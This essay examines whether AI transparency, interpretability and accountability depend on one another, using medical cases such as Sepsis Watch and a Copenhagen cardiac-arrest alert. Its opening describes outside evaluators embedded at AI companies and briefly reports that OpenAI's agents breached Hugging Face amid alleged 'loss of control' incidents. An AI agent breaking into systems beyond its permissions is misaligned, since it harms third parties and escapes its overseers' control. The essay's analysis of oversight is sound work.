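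Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Evaluators at the lowest of the three access levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

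On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ by organisation. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say in discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

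According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit Transluce has a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff, sees the report before publication and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

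OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its September principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay can protect the public if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but the public may then learn of a problem only after the company has dealt with it.

Critics doubt that the arrangement is independent enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI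 replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic's terms for METR are more generous, but both companies choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

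The evaluators meet part of Bovens's definition because they can ask questions and pass judgement, within limits that the companies largely set. They cannot fine a company or withdraw its model, though a critical report might lead customers to leave or a government to act. A court can impose consequences whether or not the company agrees to take part. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In one of them, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

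A forum also has to understand what it is judging. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face breach and had six days at OpenAI's offices in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them as saying there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers, and one said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

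## Whether each level needs the one before it

A hospital that wants someone to answer for its pneumonia network might expect to work in a fixed order. It would obtain the details of the network, make sense of them, and only then appoint someone to defend its use. The ladder claim is that this order is compulsory. It has two premises:

1. Interpretability requires transparency. People can understand what a model has learned only if information about how it was made and works is open to them.
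2. Accountability requires interpretability. People can answer for a model's use only if they understand what it has learned and why it gives its outputs.

If both are true, accountability also requires transparency. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that "accountability presupposes transparency." Transparency is often not enough for comprehension, and the ladder claim does not imply that it is.

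Each level can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations. Under the ladder claim, that each level needs the one before it, only four are possible. In the table, a model counts as transparent if it is open to the hospital, and as interpretable if the hospital's doctors understand it. All the cases are invented.

| Transparent | Interpretable | Accountable | Allowed by the ladder claim | Case |
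|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The hospital has the five-parameter formula and its history, and knows why the asthma term is negative. The head of the emergency department answers for its use. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The hospital knows just as much about the formula but has named nobody to answer for it. |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | The hospital downloads a fully documented network that no doctor can follow, and nobody takes charge of it. |
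| No | No | No | Yes | The hospital buys a secret network, does not test it, and puts nobody in charge. |
| No | Yes | No | No | The hospital buys a secret formula. Its doctors work out what it does, but nobody answers for it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | The doctors work out the secret formula, and the board answers for its use. |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No doctor can follow the documented network, but the board defends its use with a trial of patient outcomes. |
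| No | No | Yes | No | The board defends a secret network with a trial. |

The last four cases refute the claim that each level needs the one before it only if doctors can understand a secret model, or if a trial can justify using a model that nobody understands.

### Understanding a closed model from outside

The secret formula is the easy case, because testing it on sixteen invented patients shows every risk it can output. A doctor who knows about intensive care can then work out why asthma lowers the predicted risk, without help from the company that sells the formula.

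A defender of the ladder claim could reply that the doctors made the formula transparent by working it out. But then their investigation produced the transparency rather than depending on it. And they still know nothing about the training records or the company's tests.

The million-parameter network is harder because nobody can list its outputs for every combination of two hundred features, but the doctors can test one feature at a time. They could take the records of 1,000 past patients, change only the asthma entry in each, and count how often the predicted risk falls. Doing this for all two hundred features takes about 200,000 predictions, or a few minutes at a thousand predictions per second. Some patterns may appear only when three entries change together. There are about 1.3 million sets of three, so testing them all on the same patients would take about two weeks, and someone would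 then have to decide which of the 1.3 million results to read.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) accept that people can interpret a model using methods that do not depend on its type. They add that transparency can help, and that some methods need it. For example, one method traces a network's output back through its layers, which requires information about how the layers connect.

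Researchers have learned important things about secret models from outside. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered bias against Black patients in a proprietary algorithm that used health care spending as a stand-in for medical need. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, say that the researchers got around the secrecy with large, detailed datasets and some creativity, but that seeing the algorithm's reasoning would have made their work much easier.

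Outside tests can also show that something is wrong without showing why. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls such tests the least powerful of the available ways to understand a computer system. It cites a study of online advertising in which changing a user's gender changed the advertisements the user saw, including those for high-paying jobs. The researchers who ran the study could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data. If a model keeps learning while people test it, their findings may be out of date before they finish.

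Interpretability therefore does not strictly require transparency, but it does require access to either the running model or good records of its inputs and outputs. Even with that access, an outsider's understanding of a large model will usually be patchy.

### Answering for what nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not demand explanations from models by default. People expect experts to explain their decisions because experts in some fields can. A structural engineer, for example, understands the forces on a bridge well enough to justify its design. Doctors often lack this kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood.

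Doctors' explanations for their treatments have sometimes misled them. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from a breast with cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London argues that doctors had good reason to use aspirin and lithium because experience and testing showed that they worked, and that hospitals should judge models the same way. Choosing a readable model over a more accurate opaque one can lead to deaths.

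In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) calls this position reliabilism. On this view, a model's opacity is acceptable once proper tests, preferably randomised trials, have shown that the model is reliable and benefits patients. If that is right, a hospital can justify using a model without understanding what it has learned, and accountability does not require interpretability.

London also applies the argument to the asthma case. On this view, the mistake would have been to use the pneumonia models to decide who could safely go without the usual care, a task nobody had tested them on. A hospital could have avoided this without inspecting any model, by noticing that the records left out treatment. This omission affects every patient, since survival depends partly on treatment.

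This is a strong objection. A department head who knows what the records leave out has a good reason not to send patients home because of the score, even if the model is a network that nobody can read. However, knowing what is in the records is part of knowing how the model was made, so accountability here depends directly on transparency, without interpretability. The gap in the records is also easier to see in hindsight. The researchers of the 1990s noticed it because they had a readable rule about asthma.

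### A trial of AI in breast screening

Evidence of the kind London wants now exists for breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main outcome of a Swedish randomised trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in The Lancet in January. The researchers assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

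| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI led to many more cancers being diagnosed between screenings, which are often cancers that screening missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

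With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply roughly 82 cancers between screenings with AI and 93 without. Screening found about 338 with AI and 262 without, so most of the improvement in the first row of the table comes from extra cancers found at screening. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Some of the extra cancers were probably growing so slowly that they would otherwise have been found years later, or never. Finding a cancer early can save a woman's life, but treating one that would never have affected her only does harm, and these figures don't show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

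Even so, the head of a screening programme could use the trial to justify adopting AI, because screening with AI found more cancers with no more false alarms and reduced the radiologists' reading workload. The head would not have to know what the program had learned to look for in a mammogram.

### What a trial leaves unanswered

Grote objects that trial results carry over to new places less well for models than for drugs. A model can fail at a hospital that labels its data differently, treats different patients or uses different cameras, even one in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease did better than specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade. Many models that were good at detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays turned out to rely on details such as text on the image and the position of the patient's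 shoulders. More tests at the hospitals that supplied the X-rays might never have revealed this.

London's answer to part of this objection is to test models in several places and keep checking them once they are in use. Grote concedes that transparency is, strictly speaking, neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere, and that a shift in a hospital's patients can be hard to spot from the model alone. The Swedish trial therefore does not settle how the same program would perform in a country with different machines and different women, but a second trial there could.

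A second trial would not solve the other problem Grote raises, that good overall results may not show that a model is reliable for one patient. Suppose the hospital runs a trial of its pneumonia network with 10,000 patients in each group, including 500 with asthma.

| Deaths | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without asthma | 200 | 170 |
| Patients with asthma | 5 | 15 |
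| All patients | 205 | 185 |

The network prevents twenty deaths overall, so the board can justify using it in general. But it triples the death rate among patients with asthma, and the overall result does not justify sending one of them home.

The researchers could find this out by comparing the asthma patients in the two groups, but only if they thought to do so. If they made the same comparison for each of the network's two hundred features, about ten differences would look statistically significant by chance even if the network harmed nobody. The asthma difference is only just significant, so it would be hard to tell from these false alarms. Researchers who already knew that the network treated asthma as a sign of low risk would know which comparison to take seriously. Interpretability can therefore help even a hospital that relies on trials.

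Yoon and colleagues reply to London with a thought experiment. A model that passed good tests in more than one region mistakes a patient's Covid-19 for a cold, and the patient goes home and comes to harm. The doctor deserves much of the blame if they fully understood the model's faulty reasoning and followed it anyway, but if they could not understand the model, more of the blame falls on the people who developed and tested it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that interpretability is relevant to accountability.

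The example supports that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that accountability requires interpretability, because someone is accountable in both versions. It also suggests that if doctors are less to blame for a model they do not understand, they have a reason not to try to understand it.

A court once treated understanding software as a condition for judging its use. In a 2018 case that Yoon and colleagues describe, a doctor followed a program's recommendation and prescribed two weight-loss drugs that were unsafe for the patient, who died. The program may not have been a learned model. A medical expert said the doctor should be held responsible for failing to use proper judgement as the intermediary between the program and the patient. The court at first ruled for the doctor and the software company because the expert knew too little about computer programming, but an appeal succeeded.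 The expert's criticism was about what a careful doctor would have prescribed, which a person can judge without reading code.

Whether accountability requires interpretability therefore depends on the question the accountable person has to answer. A good trial at the hospital can be enough for a board deciding whether to use the network at all. But a trial gives only an average, which doesn't tell a family why this patient went home. To answer the family, someone has to know whether the patient was an exception, which usually requires some idea of what the network has learned.

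### Proving that a decision followed the rules

Some organisations have good reasons to keep a model secret. If a tax office published the signs of fraud it looks for, it would help people avoid showing them. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose a way to check decisions without disclosing the rule behind them. Their minimum standard is procedural regularity, which means the decision-maker applied the same rule to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage a particular person.

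The proposal uses two tools from cryptography. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It is a short code computed from a file that does not reveal the contents but will no longer match if anyone changes them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, it could show two millionaires which of them is richer without telling either what the other owns. A lender could combine the tools as follows:

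1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model, A.
2. For each applicant, it publishes a commitment to the applicant's data, B, and another to the decision, C.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof that applying A to B gives C.
4. If an applicant challenges the decision, a court can order the lender to reveal the model and the data, and check that they match the commitments.

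Anyone can check the proof, so applicants can know that the lender used the same model for all of them without seeing the model. The lender could also prove that an applicant's score would have been the same if their gender had been different.

Simply publishing the model would not achieve this, because an applicant could still wonder whether the lender had used it in their case. Publishing the source code would help even less, because for a learned model the code shows how the lender trained it but not the rule that training produced.

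Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. The hospital could prove that it had subtracted 0.5 from the log-odds of every patient with asthma, and the formula would be just as dangerous. The method does help to answer a complaint about arbitrary treatment, but the lender has to build it into its system from the start. If the lender later refuses to open an envelope, the court can only punish it or assume the worst about the contents.

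The proposal shows that an organisation can give the public evidence about its decisions without making its model transparent to the public. It still requires some transparency, since the court must be able to see the model if someone challenges a decision.

### Other ways to divide the subject

Authors who choose or order the terms differently also disagree about which level depends on which. Roscher and colleagues use the terms transparency, interpretability and explainability. They say an interpretation presents a property of a model in understandable terms, while an explanation also draws on knowledge of the field and depends on what the person wants to find out. The finding that asthma lowers the predicted risk is an interpretation, and the fact that patients with asthma went straight to intensive care is part of an explanation. The working definition of interpretability covers both,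 which makes it easier to overlook that someone may have the interpretation without the explanation.

They consider interpretability a prerequisite for explainability, but do not always require transparency. Scientists can explain a transparent model, or use their knowledge of the field to explain the outputs of a black box. Their account of transparency also covers whether designers can give reasons for their choices, which the working definition leaves out. Designers can write a neural network down as equations, but they often choose the number and size of its layers by rule of thumb. Full disclosure would reveal those choices without showing that there was a good reason for them.

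Because Beaudouin and colleagues count interpretability as part of transparency, the first premise of the ladder claim is true in their scheme, but only by definition. The doctors who worked out the secret formula would have learned the same things under either definition. The scheme is more helpful about what comes between transparency and accountability. It includes traceability, the ability to find out which factors contributed to a decision, and auditability, which depends on traceability. Both generally require logs of what a system did. The three levels don't include such logs as a separate item, but the patient's family would need them to find out whether a nurse had entered the wrong blood pressure.

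NIST uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how it made a decision, and interpretability for why it made that decision and what the result means to the user. In the pneumonia example, the log-odds sum shows how the patient's score came to 9%, but to understand what the score means, a doctor also has to know that it assumes the hospital's usual care. The working definition of interpretability focuses on what a model has learned, so it puts less emphasis on this kind of context than NIST's does.

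NIST describes these characteristics as supporting one another and does not rank them. Its statement that accountability presupposes transparency is easier to defend than the ladder claim, because its idea of transparency covers decisions about a system's use, including who made them and when. A board that cites a trial to defend a secret network may know nothing about the network's parameters, but it must be open about the trial and its own decision. The statement would be too strong if transparency meant only access to the model's workings. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

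Two further schemes pay more attention to the people around a model. In *Three Levels of AI Transparency*, Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz (2023) argue that research often limits transparency to the algorithm. They add interaction transparency, which concerns the user, and social transparency, which concerns society. A hospital could publish everything about its formula and still show nurses only "9%" on a screen, with no sign that a model had produced it. The working definition would count the formula as transparent, even though the nurses would not know there was a formula to inspect.

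*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) arranges explanations by audience. Its first level matches the explanation to the model, the second adds human expertise, and the third uses a language model to put the result into everyday words for non-experts. Unlike the division into transparency, interpretability and accountability, this scheme shows that an explanation may have to go through several steps before it reaches a patient. An error in the technical explanation can survive every later step, and the language model can add errors of its own. The scheme is meant to support accountability, but none of its levels specifies who is accountable when the patient receives a wrong explanation.

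## Medicine: who needs to understand what

Before a medical model affects a patient, a company builds it, a regulator allows its sale, a hospital buys it and a doctor acts on its output. They and the patient make different decisions, so each needs to understand different things about the model.

| Party | Main decision | What they most need to know | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether the model is ready to try on patients | What it has learned and which patients it fails | Interpretability of the whole model |
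| Clinician | Whether to follow the output for this patient | When the output is unreliable and what it leaves out | Interpretability of one output |
| Hospital | Whether to use the model, for whom, and when to stop | How it does on the hospital's own patients, and who is in charge of it | Accountability |
| Regulator | Whether to allow its sale | How the company made and tested it | Transparency |
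| Patient | Whether to accept care that relies on it | That the hospital uses it, how much depends on it, and what the alternatives are | Transparency, in plain words |

Everyone in the table except the patient may also have to answer for their decision.

Developers can do much of their part before any doctor uses the model. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) advises them to document where the training data came from and which patients it covers, and to explain both single predictions and the whole model. They should test these explanations, for example by removing a supposedly important feature and checking that the prediction changes. They should also find out how well the model works for each group of patients and what happens when data are missing. These checks could reveal that asthma lowers the predicted risk of death from pneumonia, but not why, which is a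 good reason to have clinicians on the team from the start, as the paper recommends.

A doctor treating a patient mostly needs to know when to disregard the model. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that distinguishes moles from melanomas very well if the photograph is good. A doctor who knows this can ignore the output when the photograph is poor, and understanding the mathematics would not change that decision. Some clinicians do want the mathematics. Bakumenko and colleagues quote an intensive care clinician who wanted to see the equation and its weights. With the pneumonia formula, though, seeing the weights would help a doctor less than knowing that the asthma patients in the records had received intensive care.

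A hospital needs results from its own patients and a named person who will act on them. A regulator never meets the patients and depends on the company's documents and records. In *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities*, Kiseleva, Kotzinos and De Hert (2022) propose that independent doctors from the relevant specialty judge the quality of a device's explanations before it goes on sale, since cardiologists and radiologists need different details.

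### What each party owes the next

Kiseleva and colleagues arrange these duties in three layers. In the insider layer, developers explain the model to themselves as well as they can and keep records of how they made and tested it. In the internal layer, developers owe clinicians instructions, performance figures and a statement of the risks, in terms that suit their training. In the external layer, clinicians owe patients the information they need to consent to treatment or refuse it. Kiseleva and colleagues call the whole arrangement transparency, so their use of the word also covers interpretability.

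For the external layer, they suggest that a doctor tell the patient:

- that the hospital uses an AI system in their care, and how it could treat them without one
- how much of the decision depends on the system
- what the system is for, how accurate it was when regulators approved it, and that it passed the required checks
- which facts about the patient went into it

The doctor should also answer the patient's questions in plain language, but does not need to explain everything. Doctors prescribe medicines without reciting their chemical formulas, and too much detail can hide the risks that matter. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add that most patients cannot interpret accuracy figures and confidence intervals, so the doctor has to explain what these mean for the decision.

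A pneumonia patient with asthma could be given everything on this list, all of it accurate, and still be misled. The patient could be told that the formula did well on past patients, that a regulator approved it, and that it used the patient's age, blood pressure, breathing and asthma. But the patient most needs to know that the 9% applies only if the hospital provides the care it is about to withhold.

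Kiseleva and colleagues argue that clinicians can inform patients only if developers have informed them, and that developers cannot explain more than they understand. In the asthma case, however, the clinicians knew the fact that the developers needed. Kiseleva and colleagues say that the needs of patients and doctors should shape what developers provide, but they say less about how clinicians' knowledge should reach developers.

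They would not ban models that nobody can fully explain. Developers should explain as much as current methods allow, and regulators can weigh what remains unexplained against the model's benefits, as they weigh a treatment's side effects. Other safeguards, such as testing, records and clear responsibility, matter more when a model is harder to explain. A team at Duke University had already built a system that relied on such safeguards.

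### Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and it is the leading cause of death among patients in American hospitals. At Duke's hospital, about one in five patients developed it, and about one in ten of those died there. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020) describe how they built a warning system called Sepsis Watch.

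An earlier sepsis alert had failed. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications. In 2016, a group of doctors proposed trying again. They believed treatment usually failed because staff did not follow up, rather than because they did not detect sepsis, since the treatment protocol required dozens of steps within six hours. The team therefore designed most of the software to track treatment. They started in the emergency department, where more than 40% of cases arose.

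The model is a neural network that processes a patient's measurements in order of time, together with a statistical method that deals with the gaps between them. The team trained and tested it on more than 32 million data points from the hospital's own records. Every hour, it estimates the probability that each patient will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The staff then use it as follows:

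1. A nurse watches a tablet that shows patients with a score above 60% in red. Every five minutes, the software also checks who already meets the criteria for sepsis, and shows those patients in black.
2. The nurse telephones the emergency doctor responsible for each patient in red or black.
3. The doctor decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. The nurse may not make the diagnosis.
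4. If the patient needs treatment, the nurse follows it on the tablet until staff have completed every step.

Only about one in five red warnings was correct, so the nurse's call and the doctor's judgement were essential.

The team did not try to explain the scores. Experts disagree about what counts as sepsis, so there was no agreed account to check an explanation against. Doctors also rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. The treatment protocol is the same whatever caused the sepsis, so knowing the reasons for a score would rarely change the treatment.

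The point about treatment is the most convincing, but it applies only after a doctor has diagnosed sepsis. Knowing the reasons for the score could still help with the diagnosis. The comparison with laboratory tests is weaker, because regulators make sure that those tests are reliable, while regulation of medical machine learning was still at an early stage, as Sendak and colleagues acknowledge. The hospital had to do much of that checking itself.

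The team focused on working relationships. Emergency doctors and the department's nursing director helped design the workflow, and clinicians reviewed patient records to choose the threshold for a red warning. The system ran for three months without affecting care, while four clinical experts who had helped design it tried it out. When it went live, team members trained nurses one to one during their shifts.

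The team also made clear who was responsible for what. A committee of managers and clinicians met every month to hear complaints and change the workflow. An outside board oversaw safety. The team registered a trial in advance, set targets for improvement and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. The developers remained responsible for maintaining the system, under the motto "we built it, we own it", and displayed its current output on a large screen in their office.

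Staff received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, which the team based partly on drug labels. It gives an AUC of 0.88 on older records and 0.94 on emergency visits from 2018. It states that the model is not interpretable, warns staff not to use it in intensive care without further tests, and tells them to stop using it if colleagues raise concerns or its performance declines.

An anthropologist with independent funding studied how staff used the system, and the project drew on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Staff may have trusted the scores too much at first, but they adjusted. Nurses also began reading the patient's record before telephoning a doctor so that they could answer questions, which nobody had planned. The model's scores came without reasons, so the nurses looked for their own. Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explanations even though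 a model's outputs do not, and that getting from an output to a decision takes a lot of work.

According to the Model Facts sheet, the workflow helped staff follow the treatment protocol, but Sendak and colleagues give no figures for this or for deaths, because the trial was still under way. Their study is good evidence that a hospital can get staff to use an unexplained model sensibly, but it does not establish that patients did better.

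Sepsis Watch was largely transparent to the people who used it. The team published its methods and test results, and the sheet set out the model's limits. It was not interpretable, because nobody could say why a particular patient scored 70%. Accountability was its strongest level. The study, co-written by Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", is mainly about how to hold designers and managers accountable, rather than the doctor at the bedside. But the designers and managers answered mostly to the hospital's leaders. Patients could question their doctors, and an ethics board protected their interests, but they had no direct say over the system.

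The workflow is also better at catching false alarms than missed cases. A nurse and a doctor check every red warning, but a patient whom the model wrongly scores as low-risk never gets one. That patient might still appear in black after meeting the criteria for sepsis, and the monthly committee discussed cases in which diagnosis or treatment had failed. If the model had learned something like the asthma pattern, the hospital would probably have discovered it only in these slower ways.

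### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

Dispatchers in Copenhagen have much less time. When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. Fewer than one emergency call in a hundred concerns a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers had been failing to recognize about a quarter of these.

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes a system meant to help emergency dispatchers detect cardiac arrests. One neural network turns the conversation with the caller into text, and a second model uses the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest. If the probability passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher should then ask again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, but can dismiss the alert. The developers made the system ignore background noise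 because passing buses and scraping chairs sounded too much like a dying person's gasps.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the system that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the system flagged a suspected cardiac arrest, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The researchers excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation. This left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

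| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, which was impossible because dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests. That rate was high partly because the trial included only arrests that the system had detected, which were probably easier for people to recognise too. Across all the calls it processed, the system detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. By a rough calculation, the alert's true effect could be anywhere from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of seven,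 so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit.

If dispatchers in both groups had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. In 32 of the 54 cases, the trial had hidden the alert from the dispatcher, so better explanations could have helped dispatchers recognise at most the other 22. Better explanations might also have sped up recognition, since the alert typically came about twenty seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.

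The system scores poorly at all three levels. The company that owns the model kept its details secret, even from Zicari and colleagues, who assessed the system with experts in medicine, law, ethics and computing. They did obtain anonymised trial data and used it to confirm the published results. Callers did not know that software was analysing their words. No one could explain why the system handled some calls in other languages and failed on others. It missed more cardiac arrests when callers had a strong dialect, spoke no Danish or were not beside the patient.

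Responsibility fell mainly on the dispatchers, who would have to justify ignoring a correct alert without knowing what had triggered it. The emergency service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020, before the trial results came out. Its managers also had to justify that decision, because the trial had not shown that the alerts helped. They could point out that the system detected more arrests than dispatchers did, but that matters only if dispatchers act on the alerts.

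The patient is unconscious and cannot consent, and explaining the software to the caller would delay urgent help. The service could still tell the public about the software in advance, and tell patients or their families afterwards.

### Would explanations have helped the dispatchers?

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) used workshops from the same expert assessment to compare two ways of developing the system. They describe a disagreement in the research literature over whether good evidence that a system works is enough, or whether its users also need reasons for its outputs.

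If the system stayed a black box, its developers would need excellent trial results covering all the dialects and accents that dispatchers hear. But dispatchers won't follow a system in a trial unless they already trust it, and the trial is supposed to provide the grounds for that trust. Amann and colleagues suggest involving dispatchers in the design and teaching them what the existing evidence means.

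The alternative is to add explanations. LIME, for example, could highlight the words that contributed most to an alert, and a dispatcher might notice that a remark they had dismissed was important. The developers would have to show that these explanations were faithful and that dispatchers could understand them within seconds. Amann and colleagues think explanations that meet these conditions would be worth having but are hard to produce. They therefore recommend deciding case by case and oppose a law requiring explanations for every system.

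They also argue that without explanations, the system does not support decisions. A dispatcher who disagrees with an alert can only obey or ignore it, and has no information to help them choose. In practice, the software would then drive the decision, but the dispatcher would still be responsible for it.

This overlooks a third option, asking again whether the patient is conscious and breathing. The answer is evidence about the patient, whereas highlighted words are only evidence about the software. An explanation might still help when the answer is misleading. Callers sometimes mistake a dying person's gasps for normal breathing, and a highlighted remark about blue lips could make the dispatcher doubt the caller's answer.

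Nobody knows whether a lack of explanations was the problem. Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no study has investigated why dispatchers did not act on the alerts. Hildt considers a lack of trust a plausible reason, but also mentions poor training and the many false alerts.

The comparison with Duke suggests that the way people work with an alert may matter more than explanations. Both systems produced at least four false alarms for every correct one. At Duke, a nurse handled the alarms and had time to read the patient's record, whereas in Copenhagen they interrupted dispatchers during calls. The dispatchers had helped design the alert and had been offered hour-long training sessions at staff meetings, followed by a month's pilot, but no colleague checked the alerts for them.

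### Interpretable by design

Bektaş and Gönen (2025) argue in their position paper, *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, that developers of medical models should build in these properties from the start. They use "shareable" to mean that hospitals can exchange data or knowledge without revealing patients' private information. Neither Sepsis Watch nor the Copenhagen system would meet their standard for interpretability.

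They share Rudin's views on post-hoc explanations and accuracy, and add that doctors are unlikely to rely on a model that cannot justify its outputs. They also want experts to be able to compare what a model has learned with medical knowledge.

One of their examples predicts the size of a tumour from the activity of thousands of genes. The model compares patients with one another, using a separate measure of similarity for each group of genes that work together. It combines the measures as follows:

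K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Σ βₘ Kₘ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Kₘ is the similarity of patients i and j in gene group m, and βₘ is the group's weight, learned in training. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for genes involved in cell growth, 0.3 for genes involved in immunity and zero for all other groups. Two patients with similarities of 0.9 in the growth genes and 0.4 in the immunity genes have an overall similarity of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The model bases its predictions on these overall similarities. It was at least as accurate as methods such as random forests, and used far fewer features.

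A biologist can see from the weights that growth and immunity matter, but not which genes in a group matter or whether more activity goes with a larger or smaller tumour. A pneumonia model of this kind might show that medical history was important but not that asthma lowered the predicted risk. It would be interpretable enough for a scientist looking for ideas to investigate, but not for a doctor deciding which patients to send home.

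Bektaş and Gönen define accountability as an obligation on "models and their developers" to be reliable, fair and compliant with the rules. But a model cannot have obligations, and the definition does not mention anyone who may demand an answer. Their practical advice is more useful. They want developers to test models at other hospitals, compare results between groups of patients and report how uncertain the predictions are. They want hospitals to keep logs of predictions and outcomes, watch for declining performance and tell users about known weaknesses. This is good advice whether or not a model is interpretable, since hospitals and developers can do all of it with a black box, and the Duke team did much of it.

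London raises the most serious objection to requiring interpretability, which is that patients might get worse care if hospitals had to give up a more accurate black-box model. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add the example of general anaesthesia, which doctors used for many years knowing its risks and benefits but not exactly how it makes people lose consciousness.

Bektaş and Gönen do not answer this objection directly, though they allow for exceptions by calling interpretable models the "default" for real clinical decisions. They could reply that an anaesthetist watches the patient throughout and can respond if something goes wrong, whereas nobody watches a pneumonia patient whom a hospital has sent home.

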